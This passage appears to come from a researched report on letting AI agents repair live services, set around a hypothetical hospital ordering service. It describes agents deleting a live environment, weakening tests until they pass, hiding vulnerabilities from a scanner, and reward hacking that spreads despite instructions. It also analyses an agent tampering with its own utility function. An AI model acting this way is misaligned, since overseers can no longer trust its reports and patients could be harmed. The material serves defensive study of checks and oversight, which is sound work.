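Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their AWS spending, and had prompted no customer inquiries. It told Reuters that the problem was confined to one of its two regions in mainland China. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also said Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The Financial Times had described a second outage involving a different AI tool, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

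The two sides disagree about blame, but in both accounts somebody or something had enough access to damage a live system without a second person's approval. In its published statement, Amazon does not address the reported decision to delete the environment. It argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. If so, that is a good reason to put the limit in the access controls, where it applies to every tool. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

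Permissions written for a person may be too broad for an agent. An employer who lets an engineer delete a live system relies on that engineer to know when not to. But banning deletion altogether would rule out some ordinary repairs. Kubernetes routinely deletes and recreates crashed copies of a program, and developers do the same with test environments. A list of permitted commands is therefore too coarse, and the hospital needs to specify what each command may act on. Its agent could be allowed to delete and recreate one copy of the ordering service but not to delete the database of orders.

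The team that runs the servers behind Kiro gives its agent read-only access to AWS accounts for investigating alarms, and 96.9% of the agent's actions only read information (Somarouthu, 2026, *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*). The agent increasingly drafts fixes as well, but a person must review them.

### Undoing repairs that fail

Read-only access is safe but leaves the repairing to people. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tried to let language-model agents repair cloud services alone without leaving them worse off. STRATUS has four agents, which detect faults, diagnose them, repair them and undo failed repairs. The first two can only read. The other two follow a rule that the researchers call Transactional No-Regression, which depends on a measure of how bad the system's state *s* is:

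μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service guarantees and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* are positive and reflect how much each count matters, and a complete outage has infinite severity.

STRATUS treats each attempted repair as a transaction, a group of commands that it either keeps or cancels as a whole. It records the starting state, runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the repair. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the starting state. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, so STRATUS keeps it. When the upgrade uses a faulty program image, severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS restores the starting state, returning severity to 15.

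Between repair attempts, the severity never exceeds its level when STRATUS first detected the fault. Reading information doesn't change the severity, a repair is kept only if it did not raise the severity, and undoing a repair returns the severity to its previous value. The proof depends on three assumptions: only one agent changes the system at a time, no attempt exceeds the maximum length, and undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly.

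Exact undo is the hardest of these to achieve. STRATUS keeps a list of its changes and undoes them in reverse order. It rejects commands it cannot undo or replaces them with ones it can, for example moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when a repair affects an application's own data or an outside system. For example, software cannot take back a dose that a nurse has already given. The lock also covers only STRATUS's own agents, so if a hospital engineer changed a setting during an attempted repair, undoing the repair might erase that change too.

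The guarantee applies only between attempts, so users still experience the severities of 24 and 30 while a bad repair is running. Because μ is a sum, an improvement in one place can also hide damage in another. Suppose the hospital gives each alert a weight of 1, each broken guarantee 5 and each unhealthy server 3. A repair that starts with six alerts, one broken guarantee and one unhealthy server has a severity of 14. If it ends with one alert, two broken guarantees and no unhealthy servers, the severity is 11, and the repair is kept even though twice as many guarantees are broken. The hospital could prevent this by requiring that no important term rise at all. A repair that deleted the dose-limit check would still pass if it ended the timeouts, because none of the three terms counts overdoses. Catching that kind of repair takes separate tests.

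On AIOpsLab, a benchmark that simulates cloud failures, STRATUS repaired 9 of 13 faults using OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the best competing agent repaired 6. When limited to one attempt per fault, STRATUS repaired 2. When it could retry but not undo its failed attempts, it repaired 3. Almost all of the gain therefore came from combining retries with undo, and failed repairs seem to have left the system harder to fix. The extra attempts raised the average time per fault from 73 seconds to 812.

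On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS repaired half of 18 faults, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. This result is less convincing because STRATUS solved eight of the problems by restarting failed components one by one, which worked because the simulated faults disappeared after a restart. Chen and colleagues point out that a restart would not fix a wrong setting or broken hardware. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and a newer one would probably need fewer attempts. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, finds that the evidence for reliability practices of this kind comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, so it is still unclear how often undo fails in a live service.

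### Whether an AI agent should respond first

Most software companies keep engineers on call to deal with failures at any hour. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that AI agents should respond first and page a person only for problems they cannot resolve. Companies set their alarms to go off rarely, he says, because each one may wake somebody up. Agents could investigate thousands of weaker signals, such as a 3% slowdown, before they turned into outages. When the agents did need a person, they would already have collected the evidence. Tane is building a company on this idea. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that another company, NeuBird, launched a product in December 2026 that puts an AI agent in charge of incident response and brings people in when it needs their judgement.

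Agents already investigate incidents quickly. When an alarm went off about a failing AI model, the Kiro team's agent posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the on-call engineer only had to decide what to do. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a similar arrangement for the systems that build and test the company's code. Claude posts a first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and its fixes are most often proposed code changes for the on-call engineer to review. Both accounts come from companies describing their own products, and they support having an agent investigate first more than having it repair first.

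In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, an engineer who keeps Claude running, calls language models superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, Claude traced a burst of server errors to about 200 accounts that were each sending exactly 22 images, then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period and identified the activity as fraud. Palcuie says he would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug.

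Claude did much worse at working out causes. The servers that run it store intermediate results to avoid processing the same text again. If they lose this store, they must repeat the work, and requests roughly double just as errors appear. Whenever Palcuie asked Claude to explain the resulting graph, it diagnosed a shortage of capacity and recommended more servers, although the lost store had caused the extra load. He corrected it six or seven times. Written instructions can deal with this mistake, he says, but the model will still confuse correlation with cause in other situations. An agent that repeats a wrong diagnosis will also repeat the wrong repair, though later models may do better than Claude had when he gave the talk in March 2026.

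Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replies to Tane. He expects agents to handle many incidents successfully, but worries about the complicated one in which an agent keeps trying to fix the problem instead of calling for help. Its attempts make things worse, and people join late. They then have to understand the original fault, the damage from the attempted repairs and the behaviour of the agent, which may still be making changes. He thinks better models won't necessarily help, because their behaviour may become more complex without becoming more like a person's, and engineers are used to predicting what people will do.

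Hochstein is making a prediction and doesn't describe a case in which all this has happened, but parts of it have. AWS's engineers had to turn off a failover system that kept removing healthy machines, and STRATUS rarely succeeded when it had to build on its own failed attempts. Tane would presumably reply that a good agent can detect when a problem is beyond its ability. But in Palcuie's example the model produced an explanation each time, which is a reason not to rely on that.

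Tane's proposal is strongest for investigation, and for repairs where a mistake would do little harm. Palcuie himself will roll back a recent change on a suspicion if the rollback is easy, then see whether the errors stop. The hospital could sort its agent's repairs on the same principle.

| Repair | Who decides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a copy of the service | Agent | One copy at a time, at most three restarts an hour |
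| Move work to a spare server | Agent | At most two of the six copies out of use, and a fresh check that the spare is free |
| Roll back last week's update | Agent | Program only, leaving stored orders as they are |
| Lengthen a time limit | Agent | Within a range that engineers have tested |
| Rewrite application code | Person | Agent proposes the change and its evidence |
| Delete stored orders | Person | Agent has no permission to do it |

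Before allowing even the first four, the hospital could follow Tane's recommendation to start by giving an agent read-only access, having it investigate one noisy alarm for two weeks, and counting how often engineers reach a conclusion the agent missed. The hospital should also count how often the agent was confidently wrong, since those errors would do more damage than missed conclusions once the agent could act.

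### Handing over to a person

An agent needs a fixed limit on its repair attempts. STRATUS allows nine retries, and it needed at least five for more than 30% of the AIOpsLab problems, so it would have solved fewer of them with a low limit. But a hospital ward can't always wait for that many attempts. If orders have stopped reaching the pharmacy, the service should page an engineer immediately and let the agent work in the meantime. Similarly, when Palcuie is on call, he sets an agent to work on an alert as soon as he receives it, and has an initial picture of the problem ready when he gets to his computer five or ten minutes later.

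When the engineer takes over, the agent should undo any unfinished repair and then lose its permission to make changes, which prevents the struggle for control that Hochstein describes. The engineer must be able to remove that permission with one command, even if the agent has stopped responding. At AWS, two hours and 44 minutes passed between the detection of the load-balancer problem and the decision to turn failover off. Engineers probably spent some of that time working out that the failover was the cause.

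A record of what the agent did would shorten that search. CNCF's *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026) recommends recording, for every action, the information the agent had, the policies in force, the model version, the explanations it rejected, the action itself and the outcome. The rejected explanations are especially useful to somebody who joins mid-incident, who may otherwise repeat the agent's work or, worse, accept its conclusion without knowing that there were other explanations.

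The engineer also needs enough practice to take over. *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) points out that engineers learn how a system fails by dealing with its routine faults. If an agent handles those, people will get only the hardest incidents, with less preparation for them. Palcuie shares the worry and says he has no answer to it. The hospital could give some of its routine daytime faults to engineers and keep the agent read-only while they work, though each of those repairs would take longer.

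## Checking that a repair has not changed behaviour

Limits on an agent's repairs reduce the damage a bad repair can do, but a repair can stay within every limit and still remove a safeguard. Suppose an update to the hospital's ordering service renames the field that holds a patient's weight. The dose-limit check can't find the weight, treats it as zero, and rejects every order whose limit depends on weight. If the agent deletes the check, the errors stop and every valid order reaches the pharmacy on time, but so do orders for overdoses that the check would have rejected.

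The orders are being rejected because the field name is wrong. Deleting the check stops the rejections, but it leaves the wrong name in place and removes a protection that patients need.

### Why a repair can pass its checks and still be wrong

An acceptance check tests only some of the cases the specification covers. The hospital's specification covers every order a doctor might place, while its test suite may contain a few dozen. A repair can handle those correctly and still get any of the others wrong.

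Suppose the limit for one medicine is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, which is 300 mg for a child of 20 kg and 1,050 mg for an adult of 70 kg. The agent could stop the errors in at least three ways:

| Repair | Passes 250 mg for the child | Blocks 2,000 mg for the adult | Blocks 900 mg for the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the check | Yes | No | No |
| Assume everyone weighs 70 kg | Yes | Yes | No |
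| Read the renamed field | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the only test is the child's valid order, all three repairs pass. Adding the adult overdose as a second test catches the deletion, but not the repair that would let a child receive three times the safe dose.

Incomplete tests work fairly well when a programmer is trying to fix the fault and the tests only have to catch slips. An automatic repairer may try one change after another until something passes. Suppose it can reach 100 candidate repairs, of which 2 are correct, 10 are harmful but pass the tests, and 88 are harmful and fail. The tests reject 88 of the 98 harmful repairs, a false acceptance rate of about 10%, but 10 of the 12 repairs they accept are harmful. Researchers call this overfitting, because the harmful repairs fit the tests but not the purpose behind them.

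More tests help with only part of the problem. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, distinguish three gaps that can lead to a false acceptance. In an evaluation gap, the tests don't fully enforce the written requirements. In a requirement gap, the written requirements leave out something people want. In a model gap, test conditions differ from real ones. A formal proof can close the evaluation gap but not the other two.

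In one example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program regenerated them when asked. Nobody had thought to specify that the store must keep the values it was given.

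Failed tests also give a repairer little help in finding the real fault. A crash usually happens close to its cause, but a failed assertion, the line in a test that compares a result with the expected one, points to the same line of the test wherever the fault lies. Adnan and Kuhn (2026) note in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* that picking the one correct edit out of 1,000 equally likely ones takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information, while a pass-or-fail verdict supplies at most one. They gave four Qwen2.5 models up to five repair attempts per task. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with some tests hidden from the models, 27.8% of the programs that still failed an assertion at the end passed every visible test.

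### The 2015 studies of automatic patches

Researchers documented overfitting well before language models could write patches. GenProg, a well-known repair tool of the time, made random edits to C programs, combined the more successful ones, and stopped when a version passed all the tests. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the defects.

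Part of the difference came from poor acceptance tests. Some checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, which normally signals success, and ignored its output. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the patches gave the right output even on the inputs used to accept them. The total of 105 was also misleading, because 36 of the "defects" were deliberate changes to the software's behaviour rather than bugs.

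Even the patches that gave the right output on the tests were mostly wrong. Of 110 such patches from GenProg, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Some patches from GenProg and two similar tools removed critical checks or introduced security holes. For comparison, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality. Kali found correct patches for 3 defects, one more than GenProg. When they reran GenProg with tests that exposed its earlier mistakes, it produced no patches, which is better than producing a false repair.

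In the same year, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues) measured overfitting directly on 998 buggy versions of small programs written by students in a first programming course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, so the researchers could give one to the repair tool and use the other to judge the patch. Suites that exercised more of the program led to better patches. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break withheld tests as to fix them. This matters for self-repair because a live service usually works apart from one fault. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse than the students.

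### Repairs by language models

Unlike GenProg, language models can read the code and infer its purpose, and they repair far more faults, but their patches still overfit the tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real faults from open-source projects. The 30 highest-ranked coding agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of those patches (19.8%) failed the stronger ones. In one task, the original tests tried only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't handle other kinds of input.

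That figure may be somewhat too high, because strict tests can also reject correct repairs. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used two language models to look for tests that require details missing from the task description, and flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark. When a model loosened those requirements, 61% of 2,186 patches that had failed now passed.

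In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a written specification and visible tests of each feature on its own, then scored the finished programs on hidden tests that combined the features. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

Security faults are especially easy to miss because ordinary tests use harmless inputs. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent systems on security tasks and confirmed 170 cases in 1,030 runs where the code passed its functional tests but kept or introduced a vulnerability. In one task, a program built a system command from outside input, which would let an attacker run their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place.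 All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents.

### TerraProbe's five layers of checks

Configuration repairs raise the same problem, and an agent that maintains a service will make many of them. Engineers often describe servers, networks and permissions in text files, and a tool called Terraform sets them up from those files. A scanner called Checkov reads the files and reports insecure settings, known as findings.

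Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, gave each of three language models a set of files with one finding apiece and asked for the smallest change that would fix it. They put the 288 repairs through five layers of checks:

1. Checkov no longer reports the original finding.
2. A full Checkov scan reports no findings of any kind.
3. Terraform accepts the file as valid.
4. Terraform can produce a plan, a list of the changes it would make to the infrastructure.
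5. The researchers can compare that plan with the one from before the repair.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 83.3% of 96 repairs passed the first layer, but only 10.4% passed the second, a full scan of the file. The drop overstates how bad the repairs were, because the model was instructed to leave unrelated parts of the file alone. A file that started with several findings would therefore fail the full scan even after a perfect repair. Counting only new findings would have been fairer.

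People then reviewed the 37 repairs that reached the fifth layer. The researchers had planted the faults in 23 of these cases, and all 23 repairs were correct. The other 14 came from real projects, and 10 of those repairs (71.4%) left the vulnerability in place even though the scanner no longer reported it. In a typical case, a policy gave a user access to every resource in an account. The model rearranged the policy so that the scanner no longer recognised the pattern, but the user kept the access. GPT-4o also removed the finding without fixing the vulnerability in 9 of its 14 cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8.

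The 71.4% comes from only 14 repairs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 88%, and nine of the ten false fixes involved a single Checkov rule. When the researchers improved the test environment so that more real-world files could produce plans, reviewers judged another 31 repairs and found no false fixes of this kind, though three failed to clear the original finding. It is also somewhat unclear what the Checkov rule checks. Alsaid and colleagues describe it as a ban on unrestricted permissions, but Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* seems to give the same rule number to a check for missing network logs. The study shows that a repair can pass a scanner's check without removing the danger, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often this happens.

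All three models were old by 2026. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested newer ones (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick) on 50 Terraform files. A repair succeeded if the file was valid, the scanner's original finding was gone and no new finding had appeared. On a single attempt, 32% to 50% of repairs succeeded, depending on the model and the prompt. With up to two retries and the scanner's feedback, 68% to 92% succeeded. In one case, Sonnet was supposed to encrypt a server's disk but instead turned off the server's public address, which looks like a security improvement. The scan detected the mistake, and the next attempt was correct.

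Newer models therefore still get many repairs wrong at first, and feedback helps a lot. But the same scanner was used to provide the feedback and check the final repairs, so Chauhan's results can't show which repairs passed the scan without fixing the problem. It remains unclear how often newer models make the kind of false fix that TerraProbe found.

### The self-repair trap

An agent that can edit tests can also make a failure disappear by changing the test. In *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, Li, Yu and Yuan (2026) studied language models that fill in missing assertions in tests of Java programs, on the assumption that the program is correct. One method, ChatAssert, runs each assertion it writes, sends any error back to the model and asks for a repair.

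In one example, the model's first version of a test checked that a pool held exactly 1 connection, but it failed because it looked the pool up under the wrong name. The second version checked that the number was greater than zero and also failed. The third checked only that the object managing the connections existed. It passed, but it would also pass if the program miscounted every connection.

Li and colleagues measured the damage by planting small faults in the programs and counting how many the assertions caught, relative to assertions written by people. They compared ChatAssert with a single request to the same model and no repair:

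| Model | Method | Tests that passed | Faults caught on shared problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Single request | 55.0% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Repeated repair | 68.4% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Single request | 61.4% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Repeated repair | 73.2% | 86.3% |

The shared problems are those on which every method in the comparison produced a passing test, 152 for Qwen and 183 for GPT-5-mini. The raw scores understate the loss, because even a test whose assertion is always true scores about 40%. Some planted faults stop the test before it reaches the assertion. Relative to that baseline, repeated repair lost about a tenth of what the assertions contributed.

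Repair still had a benefit, because it produced more working tests. When a failed test is counted as catching nothing, ChatAssert caught more faults across all the problems than the single request did. The two methods also differ in other ways, so repair may not explain the whole loss. However, assertions that first passed in later rounds of repair caught fewer faults than earlier ones, which is consistent with the trap. The researchers' own method gives the model relevant code and values from the running program before it writes anything, and then makes no repairs. It had higher pass rates than ChatAssert and caught slightly more faults than the single request, so a high pass rate does not have to mean weaker tests.

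For the hospital, the equivalent would be a test that the service blocks a 900 mg order for the child. An agent could "repair" this test so that it only requires the service to reply. The service would then pass even though its dose-limit check had been deleted.

### A checking procedure

These failures suggest a procedure for each repair:

1. Reproduce the fault before changing anything.
2. Test behaviour that should stay the same, including orders the service should refuse.
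3. Keep some tests hidden from the repairer.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same inputs and account for every difference.
5. Prevent the repairer from editing the tests.

Reproducing the fault shows that the test can detect it. If the test already passes on the broken service, a pass after the repair doesn't show that the repair worked. One failing example is rarely enough. *P2Patch* (2026) points out that an input that triggers a vulnerability reveals one route to it, while other routes may stay open. Its repair system therefore looks for a new attack that works against the patched program. Similarly, the hospital could try other medicines and order forms after the agent repairs the case that failed.

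Tests of unchanged behaviour should use inputs close to the boundary between right and wrong. *ContraFix* (2026) recommends accepting a security patch only if it removes the vulnerability and still allows valid behaviour. For the 20 kg child, the hospital could check that an order for 290 mg is accepted and one for 310 mg is rejected. These two tests catch both the deleted check and the assumed weight of 70 kg.

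Hidden tests keep the evidence used to judge a repair separate from the evidence used to guide it. They become less reliable with repeated attempts, because each pass-or-fail result reveals something about them to the agent. By Adnan and Kuhn's measure, ten results could supply up to 10 bits of information, enough in principle to identify one candidate out of 1,024. An agent will learn much less in practice, but the hospital should still limit the number of attempts and replace any hidden test whose details the agent has seen.

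Tests that the agent writes for itself are useful while it works, but its misunderstandings carry over into them. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates such tests on correct and incorrect patches, because a test that rejects every patch would be useless even though it caught every incorrect one.

The hospital could replay a month of past orders in a test environment. As when measuring capability, it should compare the results with those of the last healthy version. If the field name was repaired correctly, both versions should make the same decision on every order. If someone deleted the dose-limit check, the replay would show every overdose that the healthy version had blocked. The month may not contain any overdoses, so the hospital should add artificial ones.

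The comparison also has to cover individual results, not only totals. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, followed 5,968 runs in which a model wrote Terraform files and then revised them for up to five rounds. In 3.3% of runs, a security check that had clearly passed in one round clearly failed in the next. The figure was 13.8% when they included checks that passed for some resources and failed for others. They regard most of the extra cases as artefacts of measurement, but the stricter count can miss real harm, such as a repair that leaves one of two encrypted storage areas unencrypted. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, were old by the time of publication.

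A written instruction won't reliably stop an agent from interfering with tests. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents received programming problems in which one visible test required a wrong answer. Submissions were accepted only if they passed every visible test, so an honest agent could not succeed. The instructions said "Do not modify, delete or bypass tests" and also banned special treatment of test inputs, but cheating still emerged and spread among the agents. The hospital should therefore deny the agent write access to the tests, as part of keeping the whole acceptance gate out of its reach.

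Some tests are wrong, and a correct repair will fail them. The agent needs a way to report a test it considers wrong and explain why, so that a person can decide whether to change it.

### How many runs a random fault needs

Some faults appear only now and then, so one clean run after a repair proves very little. For example, two processes may occasionally interfere with each other, or a language model may answer the same question differently each time.

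If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, the hospital needs enough clean runs that a rate of 5% would produce them no more than 5% of the time:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

It therefore needs 59 clean runs. For small rates, 3/*p* is a good approximation.

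| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The hospital has to choose the maximum acceptable failure rate according to the harm a failure would cause. Fifty-nine clean runs would be far too few for the ordering service as a whole, because they cannot rule out a failure rate just under 5%, which would mean almost 100 failures in 2,000 orders a day.

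The original failure rate also matters. If the fault appeared in only 2% of runs before the repair, 59 runs in a row would be clean 30% of the time even without the repair. It takes about 150 clean runs to show that such a fault has become rarer.

The hospital should also fix the number of runs in advance. If run 40 fails and the agent starts counting again, it will eventually get 59 clean runs by luck. A plan can allow for one failure, but then it needs 93 runs to support the same conclusion. The runs must also resemble real use, because repeating one order 59 times on a quiet server is weak evidence that the repair will work on a busy morning with many different patients.

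### Block's repair system

Block, the company behind the payments service Cash App, uses repeated runs to repair Moneybot, an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about their money. *Autohealing Moneybot* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical fault. When a customer asked whether their account was personal or business, Moneybot said it was personal without looking it up. The answer sounded plausible, and Moneybot didn't make the mistake every time.

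A coordinating agent passes each reported fault to six specialised agents. One writes a synthetic conversation that should trigger the fault and runs it ten times on test accounts to get a baseline failure rate. If the fault appears only once, the agent extends the baseline to twenty runs. If the fault never appears, the system stops and leaves the report for a person. Otherwise, other agents diagnose the cause, write a fix and measure the failure rate again. If the fix doesn't reduce the rate enough, the agents try a different approach, up to a fixed number of times. The system then submits the change to engineers with the results attached.

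Ten runs before a fix and ten after are enough for frequent faults. If a fault appears in six of the first ten runs and none of the second ten, luck is an unlikely explanation, because with a fix that did nothing, all six failures would fall in the first ten runs only about 0.5% of the time. Rare faults are harder to check, since a fault that occurs in 10% of conversations has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten runs, and the system would then set it aside. Two failures in twenty runs before a fix and none in twenty afterwards would be weak evidence that the fix worked, since with a useless fix both failures would fall in the first twenty runs 24% of the time.

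Nguyen and colleagues say that the system has helped produce more than 40 verified fixes and has shown that more than 100 other reported faults can no longer be reproduced. The second figure deserves some caution if it is based on ten runs per fault, because ten clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 26%. Both figures come from the company's own account of its product.

A second language model judges Moneybot's replies, because a simple text comparison can't distinguish a guess from an honest answer. For the account question, Moneybot must not state the account type unless a tool returned it during the conversation. Moneybot could satisfy that rule by refusing to discuss accounts at all, which would be another overfitted repair. A companion test would catch this by having a tool return the account type and requiring Moneybot to report it. Block leaves it to its engineers to define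 good behaviour, review each change and decide what to release.

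## Whether any component should be locked

A practical reason to lock the hospital's tests is that they are useless if the agent can rewrite them. Researchers have also debated whether self-modifying systems in general need any part that they cannot change. The main arguments for such a part are that a system may otherwise corrupt its own standard of success, and that it cannot fully check itself. The main arguments against are that a system with good reasoning would change its important parts only for the better, and that locking a part also preserves any mistakes its designers made in it.

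### A system that can edit its own evaluator

A system that chooses actions by their score can raise the score by doing better work or by changing how the score is calculated. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out which kinds of agent would change the calculation. Their example is a chess-playing agent that sends its moves as text. Because of a bug, it can also send a command that replaces its utility function. If it installs a function that always returns 1, the highest possible value, it gets a perfect score however badly it plays.

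In their model, each action at step *t* affects the world and also determines two things about the agent at the next step: its policy πₜ₊₁, the rule by which it chooses actions, and its utility function *u*ₜ₊₁. An ordinary action leaves both as they were. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and the agent multiplies each later step by a further factor γ, which is less than 1, so that the near future counts for more. The value *Q* of an action *a* after a history *h* is the expected utility of the next step plus the discounted value *V* of everything after it. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which calculate this value differently:

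| Agent | Value of an action, *Q*(*h*, *a*) | Judges the future by | Expects future actions from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[*u*ₜ₊₁(*h′*) + γ*V*(*h′*, π)] | Its future utility function | Its current policy |
| Ignorant | E[*u*ₜ(*h′*) + γ*V*(*h′*, π)] | Its current utility function | Its current policy |
| Realistic | E[*u*ₜ(*h′*) + γ*V*(*h′*, πₜ₊₁)] | Its current utility function | The policy it will then have |

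Here E is the expected value, and *h′* is the history after the agent has acted and perceived the result. *V* applies the same rule to every later step, and the ignorant and realistic agents use today's *u*ₜ throughout.

Suppose the hospital's agent gets a daily score equal to the share of orders that the service handles correctly, and γ is 0.9. A constant daily score of *x* is then worth *x*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*x*. The agent can either repair the service, which will then score 0.8 today and every day after, or make the same repair and also replace the measure with one that always returns 1. After the second action, the agent would have no reason to maintain the service from tomorrow, and the true share of orders handled correctly would fall to 0.2.

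| Agent | Repair | Repair and tamper | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Tampers |
| Ignorant | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6 | Repairs only |

The hedonistic agent judges future results by the measure it will have then, so it tampers whenever honest work would score less than 1. The ignorant agent uses the original measure but assumes it will keep repairing the service however it changes itself. It has no reason to tamper or to avoid tampering, so it may tamper by accident. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop repairing the service if it tampered, and counts that as a loss, so it has a reason not to tamper.

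Everitt and colleagues prove these results in general. They show that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will act equally well by the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent reaches. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent anticipates the effects of its changes and judges them by its current utility function.

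A hospital that knew its agent was realistic would not need to protect the measure from it. But all three kinds may behave alike until they discover a way to tamper, so the hospital cannot tell from a good record which kind it has. The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification will do. A realistic agent that predicted the effects badly could damage itself, as an ignorant one might.

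A lock is easy to express in this model by making the agent's initial utility function and policy the only ones available to it. The agent then becomes a standard agent that cannot modify itself, and the option to tamper disappears, so the hospital doesn't have to know which kind of agent it has. But locking the whole policy would also rule out useful changes. Everitt and colleagues point out that some self-modifications merely make the same behaviour faster to compute.

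### A damaged repairer

When a repair agent has to fix a fault in itself, it must diagnose the fault, choose a repair and judge the result using parts that may be faulty. Suppose the tool that reads the hospital's logs skips every entry longer than 200 characters, and errors in the tool produce entries longer than that. The agent reads the logs, finds no errors and concludes that the tool is working.

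Passing a self-check is informative only if a damaged agent is less likely to pass than a healthy one. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being damaged, and a healthy agent passes its own check 99% of the time. If a damaged agent passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of damage only to about 9%. If a separate checker would pass a damaged agent just 20% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 2%.

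The separate checker might also be damaged, and so could any checker added to monitor it. The system therefore has to rely on some part that the rest of it does not check. If the agent can edit that part, a single bad repair can disable the check that should catch bad repairs. This is a reason to lock that part even if the agent has no tendency to tamper.

Instead of locking a component, engineers could have the parts check each other, which works well when faults are independent. VIGIL could plan the repair of its own diagnostic tool because the parts that detected the failure were still working. Engineers can also run three copies of a program and use the majority result. But one bad update can damage all three copies in the same way, and the system still depends on the program that counts the votes.

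The trusted part can at least be small, and people can test it from outside even though the system doesn't. In the hospital, it might be a short program that gives the agent a few practice faults every night and restores the last healthy version if the agent fails to solve them. The program needs the right answers to the practice faults and a saved version that the agent cannot overwrite, but it doesn't need to diagnose what has gone wrong with the agent.

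### What Rice's theorem rules out

A system would need a fixed part less if it could completely verify each new version of itself. Mathematical logic sets some limits on such verification, though people often overstate them. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can decide, for every program, whether the set of numbers it produces has a given property, unless every such set has the property or none does. The same holds for program behavior more broadly, so no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it will, for example, answer every medicine order and reject every overdose.

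The reason is that such a checker would also solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program will eventually stop. Alan Turing had shown that no program can do this in every case. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a perfect checker for dose-limit programs exists.
2. Take any program *A* whose halting is in question.
3. Write a new program that first runs *A*, ignores the result, and then behaves as a correct dose-limit check.
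4. If *A* stops, the new program is a correct dose-limit check. If *A* runs for ever, the new program never answers an order.
5. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether *A* stops, which no program can decide in general. So the checker cannot exist.

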